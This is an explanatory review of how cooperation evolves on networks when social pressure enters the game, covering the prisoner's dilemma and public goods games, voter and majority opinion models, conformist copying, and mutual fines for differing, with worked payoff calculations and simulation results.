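# Opinion dynamics, punishment and the evolution of cooperation on networks

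## Social dilemmas on networks and models of how opinions spread

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy those who do well, or when those who do well leave more offspring. Its best-known problem is cooperation, in which a cooperator gives something up to benefit others while a defector takes the benefit without contributing. Biologists, economists and physicists have spent decades working out when cooperators survive, given that defectors do better in any single encounter. One answer is that most individuals interact with only a few neighbours on a network, so cooperators can end up interacting mostly with each other.

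A separate field, opinion dynamics, studies how views spread when people adopt them from those around them, whether or not the views are useful. People notice which behaviour benefits them, but they also dislike standing out. Models that combine the two fields can be used to calculate whether the pressure to fit in helps cooperators or defectors.

### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S.

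The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma in the late 1970s, used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who defects scores 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a player who cooperates scores 3 and 0. Defecting is better either way, so two sensible players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

Most network studies use a simplified version, the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, with T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0. Only the temptation b, which is larger than 1, can vary. With b = 1.5, a defector earns 1.5 from a cooperator, two cooperators earn 1 each, and everyone else earns nothing. Because cooperating and defecting against a defector earn the same, cooperators are at less of a disadvantage than in the full game. According to Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Martin Nowak and Robert May, who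 introduced the weak form, found that their spatial results kept the same character when S was slightly below zero. But according to Szolnoki and Perc's *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2014), a network alone can hardly sustain cooperation in the donation game, where a cooperator who meets a defector earns clearly less than a defector who meets another defector. Results for the weak game therefore show cooperation under fairly favorable conditions.

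The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of N players either puts one unit into a common pot or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r, larger than 1 and smaller than N, and shares it equally among all N players, whether or not they contributed. With N = 5 and r = 3, if everyone contributes, the pot grows to 15 and each player receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one player defects, the pot grows to 12 and each player receives 2.4, a net gain of 2.4 for the defector but only 1.4 for each contributor. Each unit contributed returns only r/N = 0.6 to the player who contributed it, so keeping it is always better for the individual. With two players and r between 1 and 2, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma.

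### Evolution as copying

Classical game theory assumes players who reason their way to the best choice. The evolutionary version needs only players who sometimes look at someone else and copy. Suppose first that the population is very large and unstructured, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let $\pi_C$ and $\pi_D$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. From time to time a player looks at a random other player and, if that player earns more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A cooperator looks at a defector, or a defector at a cooperator, at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and switches always run towards the better-paid strategy. The share of cooperators therefore changes as

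$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D).$$

This is the replicator equation. Biologists derive the same equation by assuming that payoff is reproductive success and that each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns x on average, while a defector earns bx. The equation becomes dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture of the two. At x = 0.5 and b = 1.5, cooperators earn 0.5, defectors earn 0.75, and the share of cooperators falls. The decline slows as cooperators become rare, since there are fewer of them to exploit, but it never reverses, so copying in an unstructured population ends in defection unless some other mechanism is added.

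On a network, researchers usually simulate the players one by one and let chance into the copying. A player i adds up its earnings from games with all its neighbours, giving $\pi_i$. It then picks one neighbour j at random, whose earnings are $\pi_j$, and takes over that neighbour's strategy with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(\pi_i - \pi_j)/K]}.$$

Physicists call this the Fermi rule, after the function of the same shape in quantum statistics. K is the noise level. When K is tiny, a player almost always copies a neighbour who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less. When K is very large, payoffs hardly matter and the probability of copying is close to 0.5. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Peer pressure*, and Szolnoki and Perc both set K = 0.1 in their simulations of social pressure. At that value, a player copies a neighbour who earns 0.2 more with probability 0.88,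 one who earns the same with probability 0.5, and one who earns 0.2 less with probability 0.12. Players who copy this way are called payoff-driven.

Changing the copying rule alone does not sustain cooperation. Szabó and Fáth applied the Fermi rule to an unstructured population and obtained $dx/dt = x(1-x)\tanh[(\pi_C-\pi_D)/2K]$. The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as the payoff difference, so cooperators still die out, only at a different speed. Players also cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, so a simulation that reaches full cooperation or full defection stays there.

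### Networks

In these models, the network determines who plays with whom and, usually, who can copy whom. The simplest network is the square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals are included. Researchers normally join opposite edges so that no player is on the boundary.

Distances on a lattice are unrealistically long. Among 10,000 players on a grid, two players are typically on the order of 100 links apart, the square root of the population. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in 1998 that a small change to a network can greatly shorten these distances. They began with a ring on which everyone had links to the nearest few players, and moved a small fraction of the link ends to random places. In the resulting small-world network, a player's neighbours are still mostly neighbours of one another, but the distance between random players is short.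 Moving around one link in a hundred is enough. With four links each, 10,000 players are then roughly seven steps apart.

Both structures give players similar numbers of links. In many real networks the numbers are uneven, and the scale-free network captures this. In the model of Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, players join one at a time and link to existing members, choosing them with a probability proportional to the links they already have. If each newcomer makes two links, the average is again four, but the number of players with z links falls off only as 1/z³, so doubling z leaves about one-eighth as many players. In a network of 10,000, the best-connected member can have a couple of hundred links. Such highly connected members are called hubs. Since payoffs add up over links, a hub's earnings can far exceed everybody else's unless the modeller divides by the number of links.

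### Clusters and their borders

In 1992, Nowak and May studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, using a model without noise. In each round, every player played all its neighbours, and then all players simultaneously copied the strategy of the highest earner in their neighbourhood, themselves included. Starting from a random mixture, cooperators survived indefinitely for a wide range of b, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, by forming clusters in which they mostly met one another. This effect is called spatial or network reciprocity. It doesn't require players to remember anything or reward anyone, because cooperators are protected by their position alone.

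Consider a grid where each player has eight neighbours and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the border touches five other cooperators and earns 5, while a cooperator one row back earns 8. A defector on the border touches three cooperators and earns 3b. If b < 5/3, border defectors earn less than the cooperators next to them and switch to cooperation, so the border advances into the defectors' side. Border cooperators keep cooperating until b exceeds 8/3, because each has a cooperating neighbour that earns 8. The border therefore stays still when b is between 5/3 and 8/3.

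Defectors also lower their own payoffs as they spread. A single defector among cooperators earns 8b, more than any of its neighbours, so all eight copy it. In the next round, the new defectors earn less because many of their neighbours are now defectors too. For b < 7/5, all eight switch back to cooperation and only the original defector remains. The cluster therefore alternates between one and nine defectors indefinitely.

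A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5b, while its best-paid cooperating neighbour earns 7. It therefore keeps defecting once b > 7/5, at values where defectors along a straight side would still switch to cooperation. The shape of the border matters more when copying is noisy.

Models of noisy copying usually have four neighbours per player. A cooperator on a straight border with defectors then has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and earns 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. Payoffs at other positions can be counted the same way. At a step, where the border shifts by one row, the player at the corner has two neighbours of each kind.

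| Position of the player | A cooperator there earns | A defector there earns |
|---|---|---|
| Inside its own cluster | 4 | 0 |
| On a straight stretch of border | 3 | b |
| At a step in the border | 2 | 2b |
| Jutting out alone into the other side | 1 | 3b |

Cooperators have a large advantage along a straight border with defectors. Under the Fermi rule with b = 1.5 and K = 0.1, a border defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator across the border almost certainly switches to cooperation, while a border cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches with a probability of about one in three million. Cooperators keep the advantage as long as b < 3, so cooperation would win almost everywhere if borders stayed straight.

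Straight boundaries between cooperators and defectors do not stay straight under the Fermi rule, because players update one at a time, and the resulting irregularities favour the defectors. The first defector to convert becomes a lone cooperator jutting out from the boundary. It earns 1, while the defectors on either side each earn 2b, and if it compares itself with either of them it almost certainly turns back. Even if it survives, it has created steps in the boundary, where a cooperator earning 2 stands next to a defector earning 2b. A defector who breaks through into the cooperators' row earns 3b, more than any of the three cooperators around it can earn.

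Christoph Hauert, a mathematical biologist, built the tutorials on the teaching site EvoLudo. One of their simulations starts with a single broad stripe of cooperators with straight edges. At first, defectors cannot get into the stripe and the cooperators spread outwards. But the cooperators advance unevenly, the edges become ragged, and defectors then invade through the gaps. Small clusters break off and wander. Some grow and split, while others vanish.

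Noise in copying greatly narrows the range of temptation, b, over which cooperation survives. In *2×2 games*, Hauert (2003) gives b < 5/3 as the rough limit for clusters to survive in the weak game when copying is deterministic, and adds that noise shrinks the range. With four neighbours and a noise level of K = 0.1, Szolnoki and Perc found that defectors eliminate cooperators above b = 1.037, and that even at b = 1 cooperators make up no more than 64 per cent of the population. Szabó and Fáth put the limit at about 1.073 for K = 0.4. In this setting, spatial reciprocity fails to sustain cooperation when the temptation is only a few per cent above the reward for mutual cooperation, and the effect of any social pressure should be measured against that baseline.

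A lattice does not help cooperation in every dilemma. In the snowdrift game, where a player does best to cooperate if the other defects, cooperators and defectors coexist in an unstructured population. On EvoLudo's lattices, fewer cooperators survive, and sometimes none, because each player does best by differing from its neighbours and compact clusters never form.

### How opinions spread

Opinion dynamics is the study of how individual views, and through them public opinion, change as people influence one another. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's mathematical models back to the 1950s. In the simplest models, each person holds one of two views and receives no payoff.

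The voter model is the best-known model of how opinions spread. Mathematicians introduced it in the 1970s, originally to describe two species or nations fighting over territory. At each step a random person adopts the view of a random neighbour, so the chance that this person switches equals the share of their neighbours who disagree. Someone with four neighbours, one of whom disagrees, switches a quarter of the time when picked. On a lattice neither view has an advantage. If 60 per cent of people start with yes, the population ends in unanimous yes in 60 per cent of runs and in unanimous no in the rest.

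In majority models, people adopt the more common view around them. In one family of these models, which goes back to the physicist Serge Galam, people meet in random groups and each group adopts its majority view. If the groups have an odd number of members, a large population that starts with 60 per cent in favour almost always ends up unanimously in favour. The time this takes grows with the logarithm of the population size, whereas in a voter model where everyone can meet everyone, the time to reach consensus grows in proportion to the population size. If the groups have an even number of members, the outcome can depend on how ties are resolved. Galam resolved ties in favour of the status quo, and with groups of four, a reform then needed more than 77 per cent initial support to prevail. In another family, which is closest to games on networks, each person adopts the majority view among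 their own neighbours.

On a lattice the two kinds of model treat borders differently, and the reason lies in how often a player switches when its turn comes:

| Position on a four-neighbour lattice | Neighbours on the other side | Voter model | Local majority, ties by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stretch of border | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| At a step | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Jutting out alone | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 1 |

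Under majority copying, players on a straight stretch of the border between two views never switch, so no new bumps form. A player who juts out from the border switches at its next turn. Steps in the border drift back and forth along it until they meet and cancel. The border therefore straightens, an effect physicists call surface tension by analogy with liquids. An island of one view surrounded by the other has corners all the way round, and it loses players at each corner until it disappears.

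In the voter model, a player on a straight stretch of border switches sides in a quarter of its turns, which constantly creates new bumps. A player who juts out switches often, but it converts its neighbours just as often, because three neighbours oppose it and each copies it in a quarter of their turns. The border has no tendency to straighten, because either player in a disagreeing pair is equally likely to convert the other.

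Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001), in *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, showed the difference by simulating a large round island of one view surrounded by the other. With surface tension, the area of such an island shrinks steadily. In their voter simulations the island did not shrink, but its edge grew increasingly ragged until the raggedness was as wide as the island's original radius and the shape dissolved. They also tracked the share of neighbouring pairs that disagree. With surface tension this share falls as 1/√t, where t is time, but in the voter model on a flat lattice it falls only as 1/ln t. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, it therefore drops tenfold with surface tension and by half in the voter model.

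Small changes to the voter model can give it surface tension. Dall'Asta and Castellano, in *Effective surface-tension in the noise-reduced voter model*, let people switch only after several contrary signals had built up, and surface tension appeared. It also appears when people have to pass through an intermediate position to change views, a case that *Algebraic coarsening in voter models with intermediate states* (2008) analyses. In both cases, one dissenting neighbour is no longer enough to change someone's view. Starnini and colleagues describe a related effect in unstructured populations, where the population drifts towards the majority view if the chance of switching rises faster than in proportion to the share of opponents, and the minority view gains if it rises more slowly.

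Other models treat an opinion as a number on a scale, such as how far someone supports a policy, and let people move part of the way towards one another. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, everyone repeatedly takes a weighted average of their own opinion and those of their contacts. The group reaches agreement whenever every person can influence every other, directly or through others. Other models build on the same averaging. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore views too far from their own, and in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they stay partly attached to their starting view.

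### Where opinion enters a game

The main reason to expect social pressure to help cooperation on lattices is that majority copying straightens the borders between clusters, and cooperators gain ground along straight borders. This smoothing effect, called surface tension, does not guarantee that cooperation will spread, because it acts the same way on both strategies. It also smooths the edges of defector clusters and shrinks any small island, including the few clusters of cooperators that survive the early rounds of a simulation. For cooperation to spread, something in the model must still favour cooperators over defectors once the border is smooth, and in these games that advantage comes from payoffs.

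Modellers have brought opinion into the game in two ways. One is to change whom players copy. Szolnoki and Perc replaced some payoff-driven players with conformists, who adopt the most common strategy among their neighbours regardless of what it earns. The value of b does not affect a conformist's choice, and conformists will join defectors as readily as cooperators.

The other approach changes what players earn. Yang and colleagues kept the Fermi rule but had neighbours with different strategies fine each other, so a player is fined least when it does what most of its neighbours do. In other versions, the majority in each group fines the minority. Players still copy those who earn more, and the fine is subtracted from their earnings in the game, so a large enough b can outweigh it.

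## Calculations for populations in which everyone meets everyone

When every player is equally likely to meet every other, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out how a penalty for making different choices affects cooperation. In Yang and colleagues' version of the weak prisoner's dilemma, two players who make different choices each lose α. Because they punish each other, α includes both what a player loses by being punished and what they give up to punish the other.

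| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 1 | −α |
| A defector earns | b − α | 0 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns b − α, so cooperating is better when the fine α exceeds b − 1. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −α, so defecting is better at any fine. A fine above b − 1 therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which the best choice is to do what everyone else does. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both stable. With b = 1.5, any fine above 0.5 is enough.

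### How many cooperators there must be at the start

Which of the two outcomes a population reaches depends on where it begins. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns x − α(1 − x) on average and a defector earns (b − α)x. The difference is

$$\pi_C - \pi_D = \alpha(2x-1) - (b-1)x.$$

The term (b − 1)x is the defectors' usual advantage from exploiting cooperators. The term α(2x − 1) is the effect of the fine, which is positive when cooperators are the majority and negative when they are the minority. Setting the difference to zero gives the share at which the two strategies earn the same:

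$$x^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1-b}.$$

This balance is unstable. If the share of cooperators is slightly above x\*, they earn more and their share grows until everyone cooperates, but if it is slightly below, it shrinks to zero. The Fermi rule gives the same threshold.

The threshold x\* is always above one half. In an evenly split population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet someone who differs from them, so both lose α/2 on average, and the temptation to defect leaves defectors ahead by (b − 1)/2. A larger fine brings x\* closer to one half but never to it. If cooperators start at 30 per cent, a cooperator pays the fine in 70 per cent of its encounters and a defector in 30 per cent, so raising α makes the cooperators disappear faster.

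For a population that starts with a share x₀ of cooperators above one half, the same equation gives the smallest fine that will save them:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{(b-1)x_0}{2x_0-1}.$$

With b = 1.5 and x₀ = 0.6, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5. The critical fine falls steeply as the starting majority grows:

| Starting share of cooperators | Critical fine, b = 1.1 | Critical fine, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
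| 0.5 or less | none is enough | none is enough |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

These fines are large compared with the game's other payoffs. A fine of 1.5 is more than the 1 that a cooperator earns from meeting another cooperator. With b = 1.5, x = 0.6 and a fine of 2, cooperators earn −0.2 on average and defectors −0.3, whereas without the fine they would earn 0.6 and 0.9. Cooperation spreads because the fine hurts defectors more than cooperators, though it leaves both worse off. Once everyone cooperates, no one differs from anyone else, so no one is fined and each player earns 1.

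### Conformists in an unstructured population

Szolnoki and Perc also work out what happens without a network when a fixed share q of the players are conformists and the rest are payoff-driven. The payoff-driven players all end up defecting, because defectors always earn more. If q is below one half, these defectors are a majority by themselves, so the conformists join them and cooperation disappears.

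If q is above one half, the conformists can sustain either strategy among themselves. Suppose q = 0.8 and all the conformists cooperate. Cooperators are then the majority, so the conformists keep cooperating, while the payoff-driven 20 per cent keep exploiting them. If the conformists all defect, everyone defects. Szolnoki and Perc give the two outcomes equal odds, so cooperation averages q/2, which is 40 per cent in this example and cannot exceed one half.

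The equal odds overstate cooperators' chances. In a large population that starts evenly split, the payoff-driven players begin switching to defection at once. If the conformists update at the same pace, they soon face a defecting majority and follow it. For an even start, q/2 is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a prediction. Conformists who start with a clear cooperating majority can preserve it, but they cannot make the payoff-driven players cooperate. By contrast, a large enough fine makes everyone cooperate.

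### Punishment that can stabilise anything

The mutual fine also protects defection, since a lone cooperator among defectors loses α in every encounter. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a broader conclusion about punishment in 1992, which they stated in the title of their paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

They analysed two models. In one, punishers fined only defectors, also called free riders. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes this model as having a stable state with substantial cooperation. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, report that punishers in this model can spread at first if they personally gain more from punishing than it costs them, but never become more than moderately common. Players who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, known as second-order free riders,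 avoid that cost.

In the other model, punishers also fined cooperators who failed to punish, which removes what those cooperators saved by not punishing. But the same arrangement can enforce any rule. For example, a group of 20 might have a custom that lowers each member's payoff by 2 when they follow it. Each member takes 0.5 from anyone who breaks the custom and from anyone who fails to punish a breach. Someone who breaks it saves 2 but loses 19 × 0.5 = 9.5, so everyone complies, whether or not the custom benefits anyone.

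Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, use this idea to help explain why populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. If many arrangements are stable, which one a society has depends on its history. Some stable arrangements are harmful. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of sexual purity norms, which people in some cultures enforce by punishing those who break them.

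The weak point is the assumption that people punish those who merely fail to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* doubts that real people do this, and argues that theorists were too quick to conclude from the assumption that punishment leaves the outcome open. It also argues that the model in which punishers fine only free riders deserved more attention than it received. If people rarely punish non-punishers, the "anything else" result is much less relevant to them, but the simplest way of keeping punishers from dying out is also much less plausible.

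### Weak conformism and the punishing of defectors

Henrich and Boyd propose another way that punishers can persist, in which people copy the successful but also have a slight tendency to copy the majority, and this slight tendency is enough to sustain punishment.

In their model, people form groups of N, drawn at random from a very large population, and interact in stages. At stage 0, each person can pay a cost c to produce a benefit that the whole group shares. At stage 1, people can punish those who did not contribute, with each act costing the punisher k and the target α. At stage 2, they can punish those who failed to punish at stage 1, and so on for a fixed number of stages. Punishing costs less than being punished, which costs less than contributing (k < α < c). People who mean to contribute or punish fail to do so with a small probability e, as when a friend who promised to help someone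 move house has car trouble. What a person does at one stage is independent of what they do at the others.

After the last stage, people learn from one another. If p is the share who contribute, or who punish at a given stage, it changes by

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,[(1-w)\,\delta + w(2p-1)],$$

where δ is the payoff advantage of contributing or punishing, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and w is the weight people give to copying the majority. The conformist term w(2p − 1) has the same form as the fine term α(2x − 1) in Yang and colleagues' calculation. In an unstructured population, a taste for the common behaviour and a fine for differing push in the same way.

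When almost everyone contributes and nobody punishes, contributing is a pure loss, so δ is −1 and conformism can preserve cooperation only if w exceeds one half. Because of the rescaling, this holds however small the cost c is. Henrich and Boyd reject such a high w because no useful novelty could spread in a society that conformist.

Suppose instead that almost everyone contributes and almost everyone punishes. Someone who stops punishing now saves very little, because the only people left to punish are those who defected by mistake. There are about Ne of them in a group, so the saving is about Nek. The largest payoff difference possible at this stage is about Nα, the cost of being punished by everybody. Conformism outweighs the saving once w exceeds roughly ek/α. For punishment at stage 2 to be needed, someone must defect by mistake and someone else must then fail by mistake to punish it,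 which is rarer still. At stage i the minimum is about

$$w_i \approx \frac{ek}{\alpha}(Ne)^{i-1}.$$

With groups of 20, mistakes in one case out of a hundred, and punishing half as costly as being punished, the figures are:

| Last stage of punishment | Weight on copying the majority needed to keep that stage stable |
|---|---|
| None (contributing only) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0002 |

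Any positive amount of conformism is therefore enough if there are enough stages. Once people reliably punish at the last stage, those who punish at the stage before do better than those who do not, and so on down to contributing itself. This final step requires the fines from the whole group, roughly Nα, to exceed the cost of contributing. If they fall short, stronger conformism can make up the difference. When the fines cover 80 per cent of the cost, for example, w must be at least about 0.17. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of the penalties can explain.

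The argument depends on mistakes being rare. Henrich and Boyd require e to be below 1/N, which is easy to satisfy in a group of 20. In a group of 1,000, a size at which they think kinship and reciprocity fail as explanations, each person must make a mistake less than once in a thousand occasions. They also dismiss endless chains of punishment as a mathematical trick. A short chain still needs people who punish non-punishers, unless conformism can sustain stage 1 by itself. In the example above, conformism can do so with a weight of half a per cent. Henrich and Boyd assume that w is small and leave measuring it to later work.

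### Getting started from a minority

Both stages of this reasoning assume that cooperators and punishers are already common. Henrich and Boyd say that a population without cooperation or punishment is also stable, and that their model gives no reason for most populations to end up at the cooperative outcome. They add another process, cultural group selection, in which groups with better customs spread them to others. People in a cooperative group earn more, so members of neighbouring groups who copy the successful will tend to copy them. This process requires at least one group to have already become cooperative, perhaps by chance.

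Researchers disagree about whether conformism helps in that process. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) represents conformism as a coordination game mixed into the payoffs, in which each strategy earns s times its share of the population. If a fraction g of all learning is conformist, the mixture is equivalent to a mutual fine of gs/(1 − g). This can make cooperation stable, but with b = 1.5 and s = 0.2 (the value of s in the paper's illustrations), conformism must account for more than 71 per cent of learning.

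Molleman and colleagues then simulated chance events in a population of 1,000, divided into 10 to 200 groups, with a single cooperator at the start. People learned mostly within their group and occasionally compared earnings with someone from another. The chance that cooperation took over everywhere rose as conformist learning replaced payoff-based learning. Less payoff-based learning also means less pressure against cooperators, so to isolate the effect of conformism, they ran a comparison in which people copied at random instead of copying the majority. Cooperation did better under random copying at every setting they tried. A cooperator who arrives in a group of defectors is under pressure to switch both because defectors earn more and because they are the majority.

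This is a strong objection to the idea that conformism spreads cooperation from person to person, but it applies less to Henrich and Boyd's claim about stability. Molleman and colleagues left punishment out, and a conformist weight of half a per cent would barely add to a lone cooperator's existing disadvantage. They also mention a simulation study in which conformism did promote cooperation, because whole groups replaced other groups, so cooperators did not have to enter groups one at a time.

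Another answer changes how people punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, start from the observation that people often punish free riders in groups. As Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* explains, would-be punishers signal their willingness, act only if enough others do the same, and each lose less as their number grows. A few punishers scattered among defectors then avoid most of the losses that would otherwise eliminate them. More recent models have kept competition between groups. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, large-scale cooperation can emerge when people internalise altruistic norms. Norms about what people ought to do favour large-scale cooperation when they encourage punishing strongly enough compared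 with cooperating.

In these calculations, a minority of cooperators cannot recover with the mutual fine alone, because everyone in an unstructured population faces the same mixture of opponents. Clusters on a network change that mixture. Yang and colleagues found that a moderate fine could bring full cooperation on a square lattice when the population began evenly split between cooperators and defectors.

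## Simulations in which players are fined for differing

Yang and colleagues tested the mutual fine on a square lattice of 100 × 100 players. Each plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and loses α for every neighbour whose strategy differs from its own. At the start, each player is a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Players then update one at a time under the Fermi rule with noise K = 0.1. Yang and colleagues ran each setting 200 times for 30,000 time steps, where one step gives every player one update on average, and averaged the share of cooperators over the last 2,000 steps. The results were qualitatively the same on a 200 × 200 lattice, and also at K = 0.01 and K = 1.

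### How large the fine must be

Without a fine, cooperators at this noise level die out once b passes 1.037, and even below that they never take over completely. With a fine of 0.5 or 0.8, they take over the whole lattice when b is below a critical value.

The range of fines that achieves this depends on the temptation. When b is below 1.02, cooperation rises to 100 per cent as the fine grows and stays there. At b = 1.1, only fines between about 0.3 and 0.8 bring full cooperation, and at b = 1.2 the range narrows to about 0.4–0.6. Above b = 1.27 no fine brings full cooperation, although a moderate one produces more cooperation than a small or a large one.

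An average share below 100 per cent over 200 runs could mean that both strategies persisted on the lattice, or that some runs ended with only one strategy and the rest with only the other.

Cooperators become less common at first in all these runs, because a random mixture leaves most of them next to defectors. At b = 1.2 and α = 0.5, the remaining cooperators then form clusters, which grow until no defectors remain. With no fine, or with a fine of 1.5, the share of cooperators keeps falling exponentially. At b = 1.01, fines of 0.15, 0.5 and 1.5 all lead to full cooperation, but defectors disappear fastest at about 0.5.

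Yang and colleagues also compared lattices that settled at 80 per cent cooperators under different fines. With a larger fine, cooperators held that share at a higher temptation, with b rising from 1.001 at α = 0.02 to 1.116 at α = 0.2 and 1.245 at α = 0.4. Under the smallest fine, the defectors were scattered evenly among the cooperators they exploited, whereas under the largest, the same number of defectors formed clumps, where many of them met mainly other defectors and earned little.

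### Why a moderate fine does best

Yang and colleagues point out that borders between clusters become smooth as their simulations proceed, and that smooth borders help cooperators. A rough count of payoffs, which does not come from their paper, shows where the fine acts and why it can be too large. With the fine included, players on a four-neighbour lattice earn the following:

| Position of the player | A cooperator there earns | A defector there earns |
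|---|---|---|
| Inside its own cluster | 4 | 0 |
| On a straight stretch of border | 3 − α | b − α |
| At a step in the border | 2 − 2α | 2b − 2α |
| Jutting out alone into the other side | 1 − 3α | 3b − 3α |
| Alone among the other strategy | −4α | 4b − 4α |

The two strategies pay the same fine in every row, but the fine still matters when neighbours compare earnings from different positions, because the player with more neighbours of the other strategy pays more. On a straight border the fines cancel, so a cooperator earns 3 − b more than the defector facing it, whatever α is.

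With the fine, a defector who breaks into the cooperators' front row earns 3b − 3α instead of 3b, while the cooperator directly ahead of it pays one fine and earns 3 − α. That cooperator earns more than the defector once α exceeds 1.5(b − 1). A lone defector deep inside a cluster is harder to remove, since it earns 4b − 4α and each of its neighbours earns 3 − α. The neighbours earn more only when α exceeds (4b − 3)/3.

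A large fine also hurts small groups of cooperators. In a 2 × 2 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each member has two neighbours of each kind and earns 2 − 2α. A defector beside the block touches one cooperator and earns b − α. The block's members earn less than the defectors next to them once α exceeds 2 − b. The early rounds leave only scattered clusters, so a fine that destroys small blocks can end cooperation before any cluster has grown.

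| Temptation b | Fine that repels a defector in the front row, 1.5(b − 1) | Fine that removes a lone defector, (4b − 3)/3 | Fine that destroys a 2 × 2 block, 2 − b | Fines that bring full cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.15, 0.5 and 1.5 all do |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.90 | about 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.73 | the range closes |

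If the lone defector sets the lower limit on useful fines and the 2 × 2 block sets the upper one, the range between them shrinks as b rises and disappears at b = 9/7, or about 1.29. In the simulations, it disappears at 1.27. That agreement is partly luck, because at b = 1.2 both calculated limits are about 0.2 too high.

The predicted lower limit is too high because copying is noisy. At b = 1.2 and α = 0.4, a lone defector earns 3.2 and each of its neighbours earns 2.6. The defector usually converts one of them, but then each member of the pair earns only 2.4 and tends to switch back. The number of defectors therefore alternates between one and two without growing. Each time a lone defector compares itself with a neighbour, it has about a one in 400 chance of switching to cooperation, and it makes thousands of these comparisons in 30,000 steps. The lower limit in the simulations therefore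 falls between the fine that stops defectors from spreading and the fine that makes a lone defector worse off than its neighbours.

The upper limit is too high because a block has to grow as well as survive. When it converts one defector, the defector next to the new cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 2α, more than the block's members. The block therefore needs a larger margin than 2 − b allows.

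The estimate is least accurate at b = 1.01, where a fine of 1.5 still brings full cooperation, although the estimate predicts that it destroys every small block. At that temptation, the payoffs of cooperators and defectors at a step in the border differ by only 0.02, a fifth of the noise level, so steps move in either direction almost equally often. On straight stretches of border, cooperators still earn 1.99 more than defectors. That advantage is probably enough for clusters of more than four players to survive, and the 2 × 2 count leaves these clusters out.

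### Where the population starts

The count also suggests that the upper limit should depend on the initial number of cooperators. A 100 × 100 lattice contains 10,000 overlapping 2 × 2 squares. If 20 per cent of players start as cooperators, about 16 of those squares contain only cooperators. At 50 per cent there are about 625, and at 80 per cent about 4,100, many of them joined into much larger clusters.

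Yang and colleagues ran the simulations from all three starting points. When 20 per cent of players began as cooperators, cooperation peaked at a moderate fine for each temptation they tried. When 80 per cent did, cooperation rose to 100 per cent as the fine grew, at b = 1.01, 1.1 and 1.2, and harsh fines did not reduce it. The fine favours whichever strategy is locally more common, and with 80 per cent cooperators that is cooperation almost everywhere.

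They checked the results with a pair approximation, a calculation that tracks how often two neighbours are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each, and ignores larger patterns. It reproduced the shape of the simulated curves, including the peak at a moderate fine. Since a pair approximation contains no borders, smoother borders cannot be the only reason moderate fines work.

The pair approximation is poor at locating thresholds, though. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki) compares it with simulations of the same game without fines. As the noise approaches zero, the pair approximation predicts that cooperators survive up to b = 2, but in the simulations the limit falls to b = 1. Pairs alone cannot represent the many closed loops of neighbours in a square lattice. Tracking blocks of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 players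 instead gave the right overall pattern, and larger blocks gave more accurate values.

### Fining the minority in a group

Yang and Rong (2015) extended the mutual fine to group interactions in *Mutual punishment promotes cooperation in the spatial public goods game*. Two players still punish each other when their strategies differ, and the fine still promotes cooperation.

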